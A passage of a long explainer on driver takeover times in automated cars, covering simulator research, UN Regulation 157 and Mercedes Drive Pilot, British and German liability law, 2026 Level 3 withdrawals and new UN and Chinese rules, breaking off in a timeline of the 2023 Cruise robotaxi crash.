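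Much of that range comes from the experimenters' choice of time budget. In studies that compared a short budget with a long one, people took an average of 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time. An earlier review of 25 papers, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern across the most common budgets. People took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6, and 3.04 when they had 7. The longest average, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60.

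Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. People who are in no hurry check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they touch the controls. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgently the experiment required people to respond. A designer cannot conclude from the 2.72-second average that a 3-second warning would be enough, because people with such times typically had about twice that long available, and they still needed time to complete the manoeuvre. The results from the 60-second countdown also don't prove that anyone needed 20 seconds.

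Other conditions matter too. Zhang and colleagues found these differences within studies that compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 s slower |
| Sound alert instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster |
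| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |

The results for closed eyes, sound alerts and anticipation each come from five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect, possibly because older drivers compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to. Handheld devices delay takeover because moving the arms from a phone to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities in any car that might issue an urgent takeover request.

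Liang and colleagues use the term "takeover buffer" for the time left in the budget after the driver's first deliberate input. A negative buffer means the driver ran out of time before starting to act. They argue that the buffer should be positive but small, because beyond some point extra time stops making takeovers safer, and drivers may ignore a very early request as a false alarm. For takeovers that the car can schedule, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) supports requests that build up in stages and suggests adapting them to the individual driver.

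### Fast responses can be poor ones

In Gold's experiment, the people with 5 seconds of warning reacted at least a second sooner than those with 7, but generally drove worse. They braked more and checked their mirrors less. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Nobody hit anything in the simulated middle lane because it was empty, but a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision.

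Peak acceleration during the manoeuvres was also two to three times that of people who had been driving by hand. The average peak in the 5-second group, 6.81 m/s², is close to the braking that Uber's software classed as an emergency. The difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the shorter budget made people drive worse is the braking and the missed checks. The difference between automated and manual driving is better supported because it appeared with both budgets.

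Braking is a reasonable response from a driver who has been looking at a tablet. They do not know what is behind or beside them, and slowing down gives them time to find out, but it also endangers anyone following them.

The speed and quality of a takeover may even depend on different things. The simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used statistical models to predict how well people took over. Better situation awareness went with quicker responses, especially reflexive ones. Spare capacity, the mental effort a person has left for a new task, had more influence on the quality of the takeover. On this evidence, a louder alarm might get drivers to take the wheel sooner without improving how they then drive. Zhang and colleagues similarly note of their own data that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because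 people respond fastest when a crash is close.

### The slow tail

A designer can learn very little about the slowest drivers from an average takeover time. Suppose that 99 drivers out of 100 take over in 2.5 seconds and the last takes 25. The average is about 2.7 seconds, almost exactly the figure in the meta-analysis. At 95 km/h, the slowest driver's car travels 660 metres before they respond. If the obstacle was 7 seconds ahead, that driver had no chance of avoiding it, while the other 99 had a reasonable one.

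Real takeover times have this lopsided shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. To measure the spread, Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to hand over and resume control with no emergency or time pressure. The participants either watched the system or read a newspaper, and those reading took longer and varied more. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds among people aged 20 to 52 travelling at a simulated 70 mph. Eriksson and Stanton argue that carmakers and policymakers should design for this whole range.

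The person who took 25.7 seconds might have responded much faster to a wrecked car in the lane. The experiment measured how long people take at their own pace, so its results apply better to a planned motorway exit than to an emergency. Some drivers also respond slowly in emergencies, but experiments tend to hide this. Zhang and colleagues point out that a participant who never responds has no takeover time and is therefore left out of the average. They add that crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget.

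Those rare cases will occur regularly in a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each issued one takeover request a week, there would be 5.2 million requests a year. Even if people answered 99.9% of them in time, they would miss 5,200, and the outcome of those would depend on what the car did by itself.

### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

A fallback-ready user must stay awake, but a person with nothing to do may doze off. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied what happens when a car wakes someone up. Twenty-four people who had slept about four hours the night before came to a simulator in the evening. They had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep while the car drove. Then the reclined seat moved upright, a tone sounded, and a voice told them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. If they did nothing, the car stopped.

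Takeover times increased most clearly after the lightest stage of sleep. After deeper sleep the increase was not statistically significant, but people made more driving errors, a more serious problem that takeover times alone would not reveal. Brain recordings after deeper sleep still showed slow, sleep-like activity, while heart rate had gone up. Tomzig and colleagues think the higher heart rate may reflect the stress of having to act while groggy. They advise against waking people from deep sleep to drive, and say that anyone who is woken this way needs enough time to recover first. The test was fairly easy, because people took over on a straight rural road with no other traffic.

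Without time pressure, people need far longer to wake up and take over. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, a study with Level 4 cars in mind, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people nap in a simulator over 33 drives. After the alarm, the participants took 1.5 minutes on average, and about 3.5 minutes at most, to switch off the automation. Like the newspaper study, this one measured a comfortable time, not the shortest possible one, and nine people are too few to show how long the slowest people would need.

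There is little evidence from real roads. The literature review *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* lists a lack of real-world verification among the field's weaknesses, along with too little variety in the takeover scenarios.

### How far the results apply to real driving

De Winter and colleagues think that much of this research bears little resemblance to real automated driving. Two of them had contributed to it, de Winter through the meta-analysis and Stanton through the newspaper experiment. By their count, 96% of the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators. Participants drove for a mean of 51 minutes, including practice, and half of the experiments lasted 36 minutes or less, which leaves little time to become bored or sleepy. Simulator studies have also found that people drive worse just after a period of automation, and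 Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that longer periods seem to increase this effect.

Participants also know that something is going to happen. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, each person took over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Someone who has just answered eight requests is better prepared for the next than a commuter who hasn't had one in months, and an hour-long experiment can't recreate the commuter's situation. Since people respond about a second faster to a second request, averages from repeated trials probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road.

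Participants may, however, take back control more slowly in a simulator than they would in a real car, because they can't get hurt and so feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues suggest trusting the direction of the simulator effects more than the exact number of seconds.

The few results from real roads are broadly reassuring. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023) studied 30 people in an automated car on public roads. Each received four takeover requests, each after five or six minutes of automated driving. They were free to do other things, but were already looking at the road ahead for 38% of the requests. All of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds. For 72% of the requests, they looked first at the instrument panel, which suggests that a warning there can draw drivers' eyes to the panel before they start to act.

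In total, drivers responded in time to all 120 requests. But if the true failure rate were 2.5%, 120 successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, even if each response were independent. A study of this size therefore cannot rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a large fleet. Liang and colleagues cite a larger set of 1,143 real takeovers from four manufacturers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but those drivers were test drivers whose job was to supervise the car.

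De Winter and colleagues suspect that researchers still use time budgets of 5 to 7 seconds because they are convenient. A shorter budget makes some participants crash, which spoils the data, and a longer one produces takeover times that vary too much to compare easily. The 2026 experiment with the takeover button again used 5 seconds, on the grounds that earlier studies had found this long enough for drivers to begin responding without encouraging them to rely too much on the system.

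### How far ahead the car must see

To give its user 10 seconds to take back control, for example, a car must recognise a problem 10 seconds before reaching it. At a constant 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, it must recognise a stationary obstacle from 361 metres away.

| Time before reaching the obstacle | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (mean takeover time in the meta-analysis) | 45 m | 72 m | 98 m |
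| 7 s (a common experimental budget) | 117 m | 185 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest person in the newspaper study) | 428 m | 678 m | 928 m |
| 90 s (average after a nap) | 1,500 m | 2,375 m | 3,250 m |

The first row gives only the distance covered before the average driver begins to act, and the driver still needs room to brake or change lanes. If the obstacle is moving the same way, the warning distance depends on the difference in speed. A car doing 130 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h closes the gap at 50 km/h, so 10 seconds of warning requires 139 metres.

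A stationary car, or cargo fallen from a lorry, is much harder to warn the driver about in time. To give 10 seconds' warning at 130 km/h, the system must detect the object from 361 metres away, and determine that it is in the lane and that the car cannot deal with it. It must do this at night and in rain, and a bend or a van in front can block the view. De Winter and colleagues doubted that cars would have sensors that could do this reliably even at 233 metres, the distance a car travels in 7 seconds at 120 km/h.

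They add that a car able to detect the obstacle so early should also be able to brake for it. The arithmetic supports this. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so at 3 m/s², less than half of what Uber's software treated as an emergency, a car stops from 130 km/h in 217 metres. At that speed it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, so a 10-second warning leaves enough room for it to stop by itself with 144 metres to spare. Any warning longer than about six seconds would be enough. A person might do better by driving around the obstacle, since a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard, so the car has reason to ask for help while it brakes, but it should not depend on getting it.

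Takeover requests make more sense for motorway exits and planned roadworks that are on the car's map. De Winter and colleagues see no reason not to give drivers 20 seconds or more in these cases. In heavy rain, the car can slow down to give the driver more time. If a vehicle ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle 2 seconds away, even an attentive driver would struggle, so the car has to brake immediately.

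Some cars give drivers hardly any warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations beyond their steering abilities. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both warnings were shorter than the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis, 0.69 seconds.

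The system may also never request a takeover, as in the Autopilot crashes where it did not detect the hazard. Participants received a request in 93% of the cases in the meta-analysis, and de Winter and colleagues want more research on takeovers without one. They cite an analysis that found a person initiated about three-quarters of 159,840 disengagements of self-driving test cars. Some of those drivers were probably being cautious, and the car might have handled the situation, but someone reading a newspaper could not have stepped in.

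## Mercedes Drive Pilot and the rules for cars that let the driver look away

Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany in May 2022, as an option on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It does all the driving on motorways, and the person behind the wheel may stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. Drive Pilot was the first system approved under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for such systems. BMW followed in 2024 with a similar system, Personal Pilot L3, in the 7 Series. By 2026, both companies were withdrawing their systems, while other carmakers were preparing to launch their own.

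### Where Drive Pilot works and when it hands back

At first, Drive Pilot worked only up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited it to traffic jams. An update in early 2025 raised the limit to 95 km/h in Germany, as long as the car was in the right-hand lane with another vehicle ahead of it. BMW's system stayed at 60 km/h. In the United States, Mercedes offered Drive Pilot in California and Nevada at up to 40 mph.

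Both German systems worked only in good weather on motorways the manufacturer had approved. According to an April 2026 market review by S&P Global, the equipment included lidar, radar, cameras, powerful computers and weather data, and cost the buyer €6,000 to €7,000. Drive Pilot also has microphones that listen for sirens and a sensor in a wheel arch that detects a wet road.

While the system is on, the driver can answer emails, browse the web or watch a film on the central screen. They must not sleep, undo the seat belt or leave the seat, because they may have to drive again within seconds.

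Regulation 157 divides the reasons for a takeover request, which it calls a transition demand, into planned and unplanned events. A motorway exit is planned, because it can be foreseen from the start of the trip. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle, and a load falling from a lorry. The car must also issue a request if it detects a fault that stops it from meeting the regulation, or if the driver unbuckles the belt. Pressing a pedal or switching on the indicator also triggers a request, because it counts as a sign that the driver wants to take over.

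### One handover under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place to stop.

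Suppose a car is travelling at 95 km/h while its driver watches a film, and its sensors detect roadworks that are not on the map. The regulation requires a takeover request as soon as the car detects them. If the driver ignores it, events follow this order:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a warning with a sound or vibration, stops the film, and keeps driving |
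| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include a vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre: switches on the hazard lights and begins to slow down |
| About 17 seconds at the earliest | Comes to a stop and switches the system off, leaving the hazard lights on |

The last time is calculated from the braking rate in the regulation. Manufacturers must aim for braking no harder than 4 m/s² in this manoeuvre, and at that rate a car takes 6.6 seconds to stop from 95 km/h. It travels 264 metres in the first ten seconds and another 87 while braking, for a total of about 350 metres. From 130 km/h, the total is about 525 metres.

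The regulation requires the car to wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, a little longer than the 5 to 7 seconds usual in experiments, and sets no upper limit. The driver can still take over after the manoeuvre has begun. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off by itself, and the driver has to restart it before using the system again.

The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest. If it can change lanes, that may be the hard shoulder. It normally has to wait three seconds after beginning the manoeuvre before it starts changing lanes, to give other traffic some notice. A car that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane.

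If the roadworks are closer than 350 metres, the car cannot continue at full speed for ten seconds while it waits for the driver to respond. It may slow down as soon as it issues the request, and it must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed. This fits the argument by de Winter and colleagues that a car able to detect a hazard early enough to warn its driver should also be able to brake. For a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

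When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a request to take over, the system switches off only if it also confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is a sensible precaution, since some drivers take control before they have looked up. Drivers can still bypass this check by steering firmly or by braking while holding the wheel, though the regulation lets the system require more steering force from someone who appears inattentive.

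After the handover, the car must not automatically switch to a Level 2 system. It may reduce its steering support gradually, but the driver has to do all the driving. The rule avoids the confusion that NHTSA found among Autopilot users about which functions were still on.

The car can stop a film only if the film is playing on a built-in screen. A driver reading a novel or typing on a phone has to put it down first, which slows the takeover.

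### Checking that someone can take over

Regulation 157 requires the car to monitor its driver throughout, because a sleeping driver can't respond to a takeover request. This check is less demanding than in a Level 2 car. The driver may look anywhere, so the car only has to confirm that they are in position and able to respond.

If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, the car issues a takeover request. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements, or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must assume that the driver is unavailable and give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not respond to the warning within 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request.

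A driver could in theory fall asleep just after showing both signs. The car might then take 30 seconds to detect this, sound its warning for 15 seconds, wait 10 seconds after the takeover request, and need 6.6 seconds to stop from 95 km/h. It would cover about 1.5 kilometres in just over a minute. A good camera would probably detect closed eyes much sooner. The car is still driving itself during this time, so the delay matters only if it needs help in that minute.

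The check cannot show whether someone is ready to drive well. A person absorbed in a spreadsheet blinks and moves their head normally but does not know what is in the next lane. The regulation therefore gives the driver time to take over.

### Emergencies too sudden for a handover

If a van swerves into the lane two seconds ahead, a takeover request would come too late. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre whenever braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent an imminent collision. The car brakes, as hard as it can if necessary, and may also swerve. It may cross into another lane only if its sensors cover the front, side and rear well enough to judge the risk. When the danger has passed, the car carries on driving, and the driver need not do anything.

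The regulation specifies which of these collisions the car must avoid. For a vehicle that cuts in at a steady, lower speed, it uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the difference in their speeds. The car must avoid the crash if this time, when the other vehicle has just entered the lane, is longer than:

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

Here, *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would just remove that difference before impact, and the extra 0.35 seconds gives the system time to respond. If the car is doing 90 km/h and a van cuts in at 54 km/h, the difference is 10 m/s and the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres, which is too little time for a distracted person to take over. The rule applies only if the van's sideways movement was visible for at least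 0.72 seconds beforehand.

The requirement for pedestrians is weaker. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid someone walking across its path in plain view. Above that, it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". People on foot are rare on motorways, but a driver whose car has broken down may be walking beside it, and the regulation does not require an automated car travelling at 95 km/h to avoid them.

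Severe failures are another exception to the ten-second wait. If the power supply or brakes fail, or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. If the failure leaves the car unable to meet all the other requirements, it must at least try to return control safely, so the person may still be an important part of the fallback.

None of these measures helps if the car misreads the road and fails to detect the error. The regulation requires the system to check itself continuously and to detect every situation in which it needs to hand over to the driver. Manufacturers have to demonstrate this to an independent testing body on a track, on public roads and through an audit of their safety work. These requirements make undetected errors less likely but cannot rule them out.

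### Who answers in law

Regulation 157 covers how a manufacturer gets a car approved, but leaves the driver's duties to national law. It has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records, but S&P Global says only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have changed their own laws to allow these systems on the road. An internationally approved system could therefore still be of little use to a car's owner abroad.

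Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car drives itself only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Level 2 cars don't qualify, however well they steer, because a person has to monitor them. Before authorising a car as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised car drives itself.

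For each authorised car, a company called the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the company, order it to correct problems, or suspend the authorisation. Managers can face criminal charges if the company hides or falsifies safety information.

A person who sits in the driver's seat while an authorised system is driving is the "user-in-charge". They are immune from prosecution for how the car drives, so they commit no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They keep the driver's other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts, and they must be fit to drive.

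The immunity continues after a takeover request, during what the Act calls the transition period. The car must give the user enough time to prepare, continue to drive safely in the meantime, and be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The immunity ends when the period does, whether or not the user has taken control. A user who sleeps through the request could then face prosecution if the car stops dangerously in a motorway lane.

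This arrangement can be harsh, because a person can become legally responsible for a car they are not yet driving. Somebody who needs 15 seconds to understand the traffic may have done nothing wrong. How harsh it is depends largely on the length of the transition period, which the Act leaves to the conditions of each authorisation. But a user who could ignore every request to take over without consequences would have little reason to stay awake.

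An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, lets anyone injured by a car that is driving itself claim from the car's insurer without proving who was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible.

Some cars, such as driverless taxis, have no user-in-charge, and everyone on board is a passenger. For these cars, the Act provides for a licensed operator, who has to oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

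Drivers in Britain will not have this immunity until the Act's authorisation scheme starts. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward permits for small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act earlier, in 2017, but kept the person who switches on the system as the legal driver. They may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the car prompts them or if it should be obvious to them that the system can no longer work as intended. The owner's insurer normally compensates victims and can pursue the manufacturer if the car was defective. A 2021 amendment allows driverless cars in approved areas, with a human technical supervisor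 who can remotely switch off the automation or authorise a manoeuvre.

| Moment | Britain, when the Act is fully in force | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives normally | User immune from driving offences; the company answers for the driving | User is still the driver, but may look away |
| A tyre bursts and the car issues no request | User still immune | Driver must take over if the problem is obvious |
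| The car has issued a request | User immune until the transition period ends | Driver must take over without delay |
| Nobody has responded in time | Immunity ends | Driver has breached a legal duty |

The main difference is whether the user must respond to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, without being asked. German law says they must, and SAE International expects the same of a fallback-ready user. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose work led to the British Act, considered this and rejected it. They thought that a person who had been told they could look away should have to respond only to a clear request. Their rule is fairer, because people differ greatly in what they notice while reading. It also puts more pressure on the manufacturer, since the car has to detect every fault that matters.

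Elsewhere, the law is less settled. S&P Global writes that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, but a law journal article cited in a Reuters report on TimesLIVE calls responsibility for Level 3 crashes in the United States murky. S&P Global's statement also oversimplifies the law in Britain and Germany, where insurers pay the victim first and a criminal court may separately consider whether the person in the seat is criminally responsible.

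### The dispute over Level 3

Supporters of Level 3 argue that, unlike Level 2, it gives drivers back their time. Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric vehicles, software and design, told Reuters that with a system that lets drivers look away, "we can start saving them time immediately", and at an affordable price.

Responsibility is also clearer at Level 3 than it was in the Benavides case, where a jury had to divide the blame. With Drive Pilot, either the system or the person is driving at any given moment, and the car's records show which. Regulation 157 requires every car it covers to store data from which investigators can work out how the system and the driver interacted. Responding to a loud alarm is also easier for the user than watching reliable automation for an hour.

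Critics object mainly to the handover. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that it was a major technical challenge to build a car that detects when it needs a human, warns the driver, and keeps driving until the driver takes over. He said the handover would take at least six seconds and probably much longer. He would prefer Level 4 systems that work in enough conditions to be useful.

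Others doubt that Level 3 is worth the money. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed the industry and estimated that a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo and now a director of the electric carmaker Rivian, said that companies and customers who had tried Level 3 were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". His work at Waymo, which develops Level 4 cars, may have influenced his view.

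The safety objection is strong against a Level 3 car that depends on its user, but weaker against one that follows Regulation 157. The regulation requires the car to brake for obstacles and to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, so a slow response does not usually lead straight to a crash. The remaining danger is that the car may stop in a motorway lane, which is a serious hazard at night, as the BlueCruise crashes showed. A more capable car could drive on to the next exit.

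This also weakens the case for Level 3, because a car that can always reach a safe stop hardly needs a person on standby. The person would then mainly be there to continue the journey when the system reaches its limits, a convenience that may be valuable to a car owner. Someone who commutes on a motorway and lives on a country lane can drive the last few miles themselves, whereas a Level 4 car without controls would be useless to them until it could handle the lane too.

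Practical experience has not settled the question. Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot have sold in small numbers and have been used mostly at low speeds on good roads in good weather. Even a perfect record under those conditions would tell us little about handovers at 130 km/h in a large fleet.

### Withdrawals and new plans in 2026

Mercedes, the only company to have introduced Level 3 in the United States, had halted its programme by February 2026 because of weak demand, according to Reuters. The system's limited speed, restricted conditions and geographic boundaries had held demand back. In April, S&P Global expected the company to drop Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS that year. A spokesperson said Mercedes planned an upgraded Level 3 system in a few years.

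BMW is leaving Personal Pilot out of the revised 7 Series. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its system in 2025 before selling it, citing high costs, the difficulty of proving the system safe, and limited consumer interest.

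Neither Mercedes nor BMW gave dangerous handovers as a reason, but safety and demand are connected. Regulation 157 had allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023, yet Drive Pilot reached only 95 km/h. A higher speed requires sensors with a longer range and more evidence that the system works. Customers were paying several thousand euros for a feature that switched off when the traffic jam cleared or it started to rain.

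Both companies are now promoting Level 2 systems instead. BMW's newer motorway assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and costs far less than Personal Pilot. Mercedes has developed a system with the chipmaker Nvidia that also works in cities. These systems are more useful on most journeys and are a reasonable commercial choice, but the driver has to supervise again.

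Other companies are moving in the opposite direction. Ford plans to offer Level 3 on affordable electric models from 2028. General Motors has announced a system for the same year, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Honda also plans to offer Level 3. Ford's decision to start with cheaper cars will test whether price was the problem. Ford will also have to show that its new system detects stationary vehicles better than the BlueCruise cars did, because a Level 3 driver will not be watching for them.

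China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, a Changan saloon for speeds up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox for up to 80 km/h. The approvals restricted who could operate the cars and where, among other conditions. Ji Xuehong, an automotive researcher at North China University of Technology, expected Level 3 to reach large-scale use between the second half of 2026 and 2027. Joel Johnson, a strategist who has worked with General Motors, told Reuters that the only reasons for carmakers to offer such systems were to compete with Waymo or to charge more. Carmakers may not be able to charge more for long, because Chinese brands such as BYD already include advanced Level 2 features in the price of the car.

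S&P Global expects Level 2 to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030. But it thinks cheaper sensors and better software will make later Level 3 systems easier to justify than the first ones.

### The UN regulation of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted much broader rules, which cover both Level 3 and driverless systems in cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles. An automated system must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and manufacturers must keep monitoring it after sale.

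The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, a feature that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". A feature that does not need a fallback user must reach that condition without one.

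"Mitigated" is a more modest word than the "minimal" in SAE International's term, which critics had found misleading. The requirements for the stop were still under discussion shortly before the vote. In April, SAE proposed a correction to the draft of the non-binding guidance, which suggested that the two kinds of feature could meet different standards. Under SAE's wording, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when they leave their design domain. In May, another proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set the braking during certain fallbacks at 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157.

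The forum adopted the rules in two versions, under two treaties with different members, and reports conflict on when they take effect. UN Regulation 185 is the version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including those in the European Union, Japan and Britain. In a formal notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave these countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A UN official also forecast January 2027 in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News expected the rules to enter into force in "roughly one month", which is wrong for this regulation.

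The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China. The forum established it with the vote on 24 June, but manufacturers don't have to follow it until a country writes it into its own law. Countries have no common date for doing this, and none has to accept a car because another has approved it.

### China's GB 44721-2026

China quickly turned the global rules into national ones. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported two days after the vote that the country was preparing more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. The resulting standard, GB 44721-2026, is China's first mandatory safety standard for such systems. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

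China's first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems requires a Level 3 car to monitor whether its driver is able to take over (蔺, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, Beijing Business Today, 2026). The car must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive person. The standard also specifies when a car must start a minimum risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). It includes rules for remote assistance, according to TechNode.

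The February draft was stricter than Regulation 157 about where a car may stop. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that if the driver did not respond to a takeover request, the system had to be able to move the car to a place where it would not obstruct traffic and stop there. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) noted that this brought Chinese Level 3 cars closer to SAE's Level 4. The published summaries of the final standard mention the manoeuvre but not the need to stop clear of traffic, so it is uncertain whether the requirement survived in full. If it did, a Chinese Level 3 car will need most of the abilities of a Level 4 one, and when the driver fails to respond, the car should stop on the hard shoulder more often than in a live lane.

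China is also revising its traffic law. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, describes a draft that the legislature published in August. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation unless it could prove that the automation was not to blame. This rule resembles the British immunity but puts the burden of proof on the company. The consultation ended in September, and the draft had not become law by late November.

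## Driverless taxis: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in the 2025 power cut

A Level 3 car can prompt its user to take over, and can stop if the user doesn't respond. A driverless taxi carries only passengers, so the software has to perform the fallback itself, usually by stopping the car in a minimal risk condition. This removes the handover that makes Level 3 so contentious, but the software must choose the right way to stop, sometimes just after a collision, when its information is poorest.

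In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over before anyone could advise it, dragging her along the road. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, blocked streets while they waited for advice from remote staff, who had more requests than they could answer.

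### The Cruise crash

Cruise had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since September 2021. After the crash, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. It also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Neither firm assessed the company's safety practices as a whole. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports' timelines and drew his own safety lessons.

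At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board was waiting at a red light at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

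The table counts time from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has sped up to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
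| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
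| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds makes the car begin to stop |
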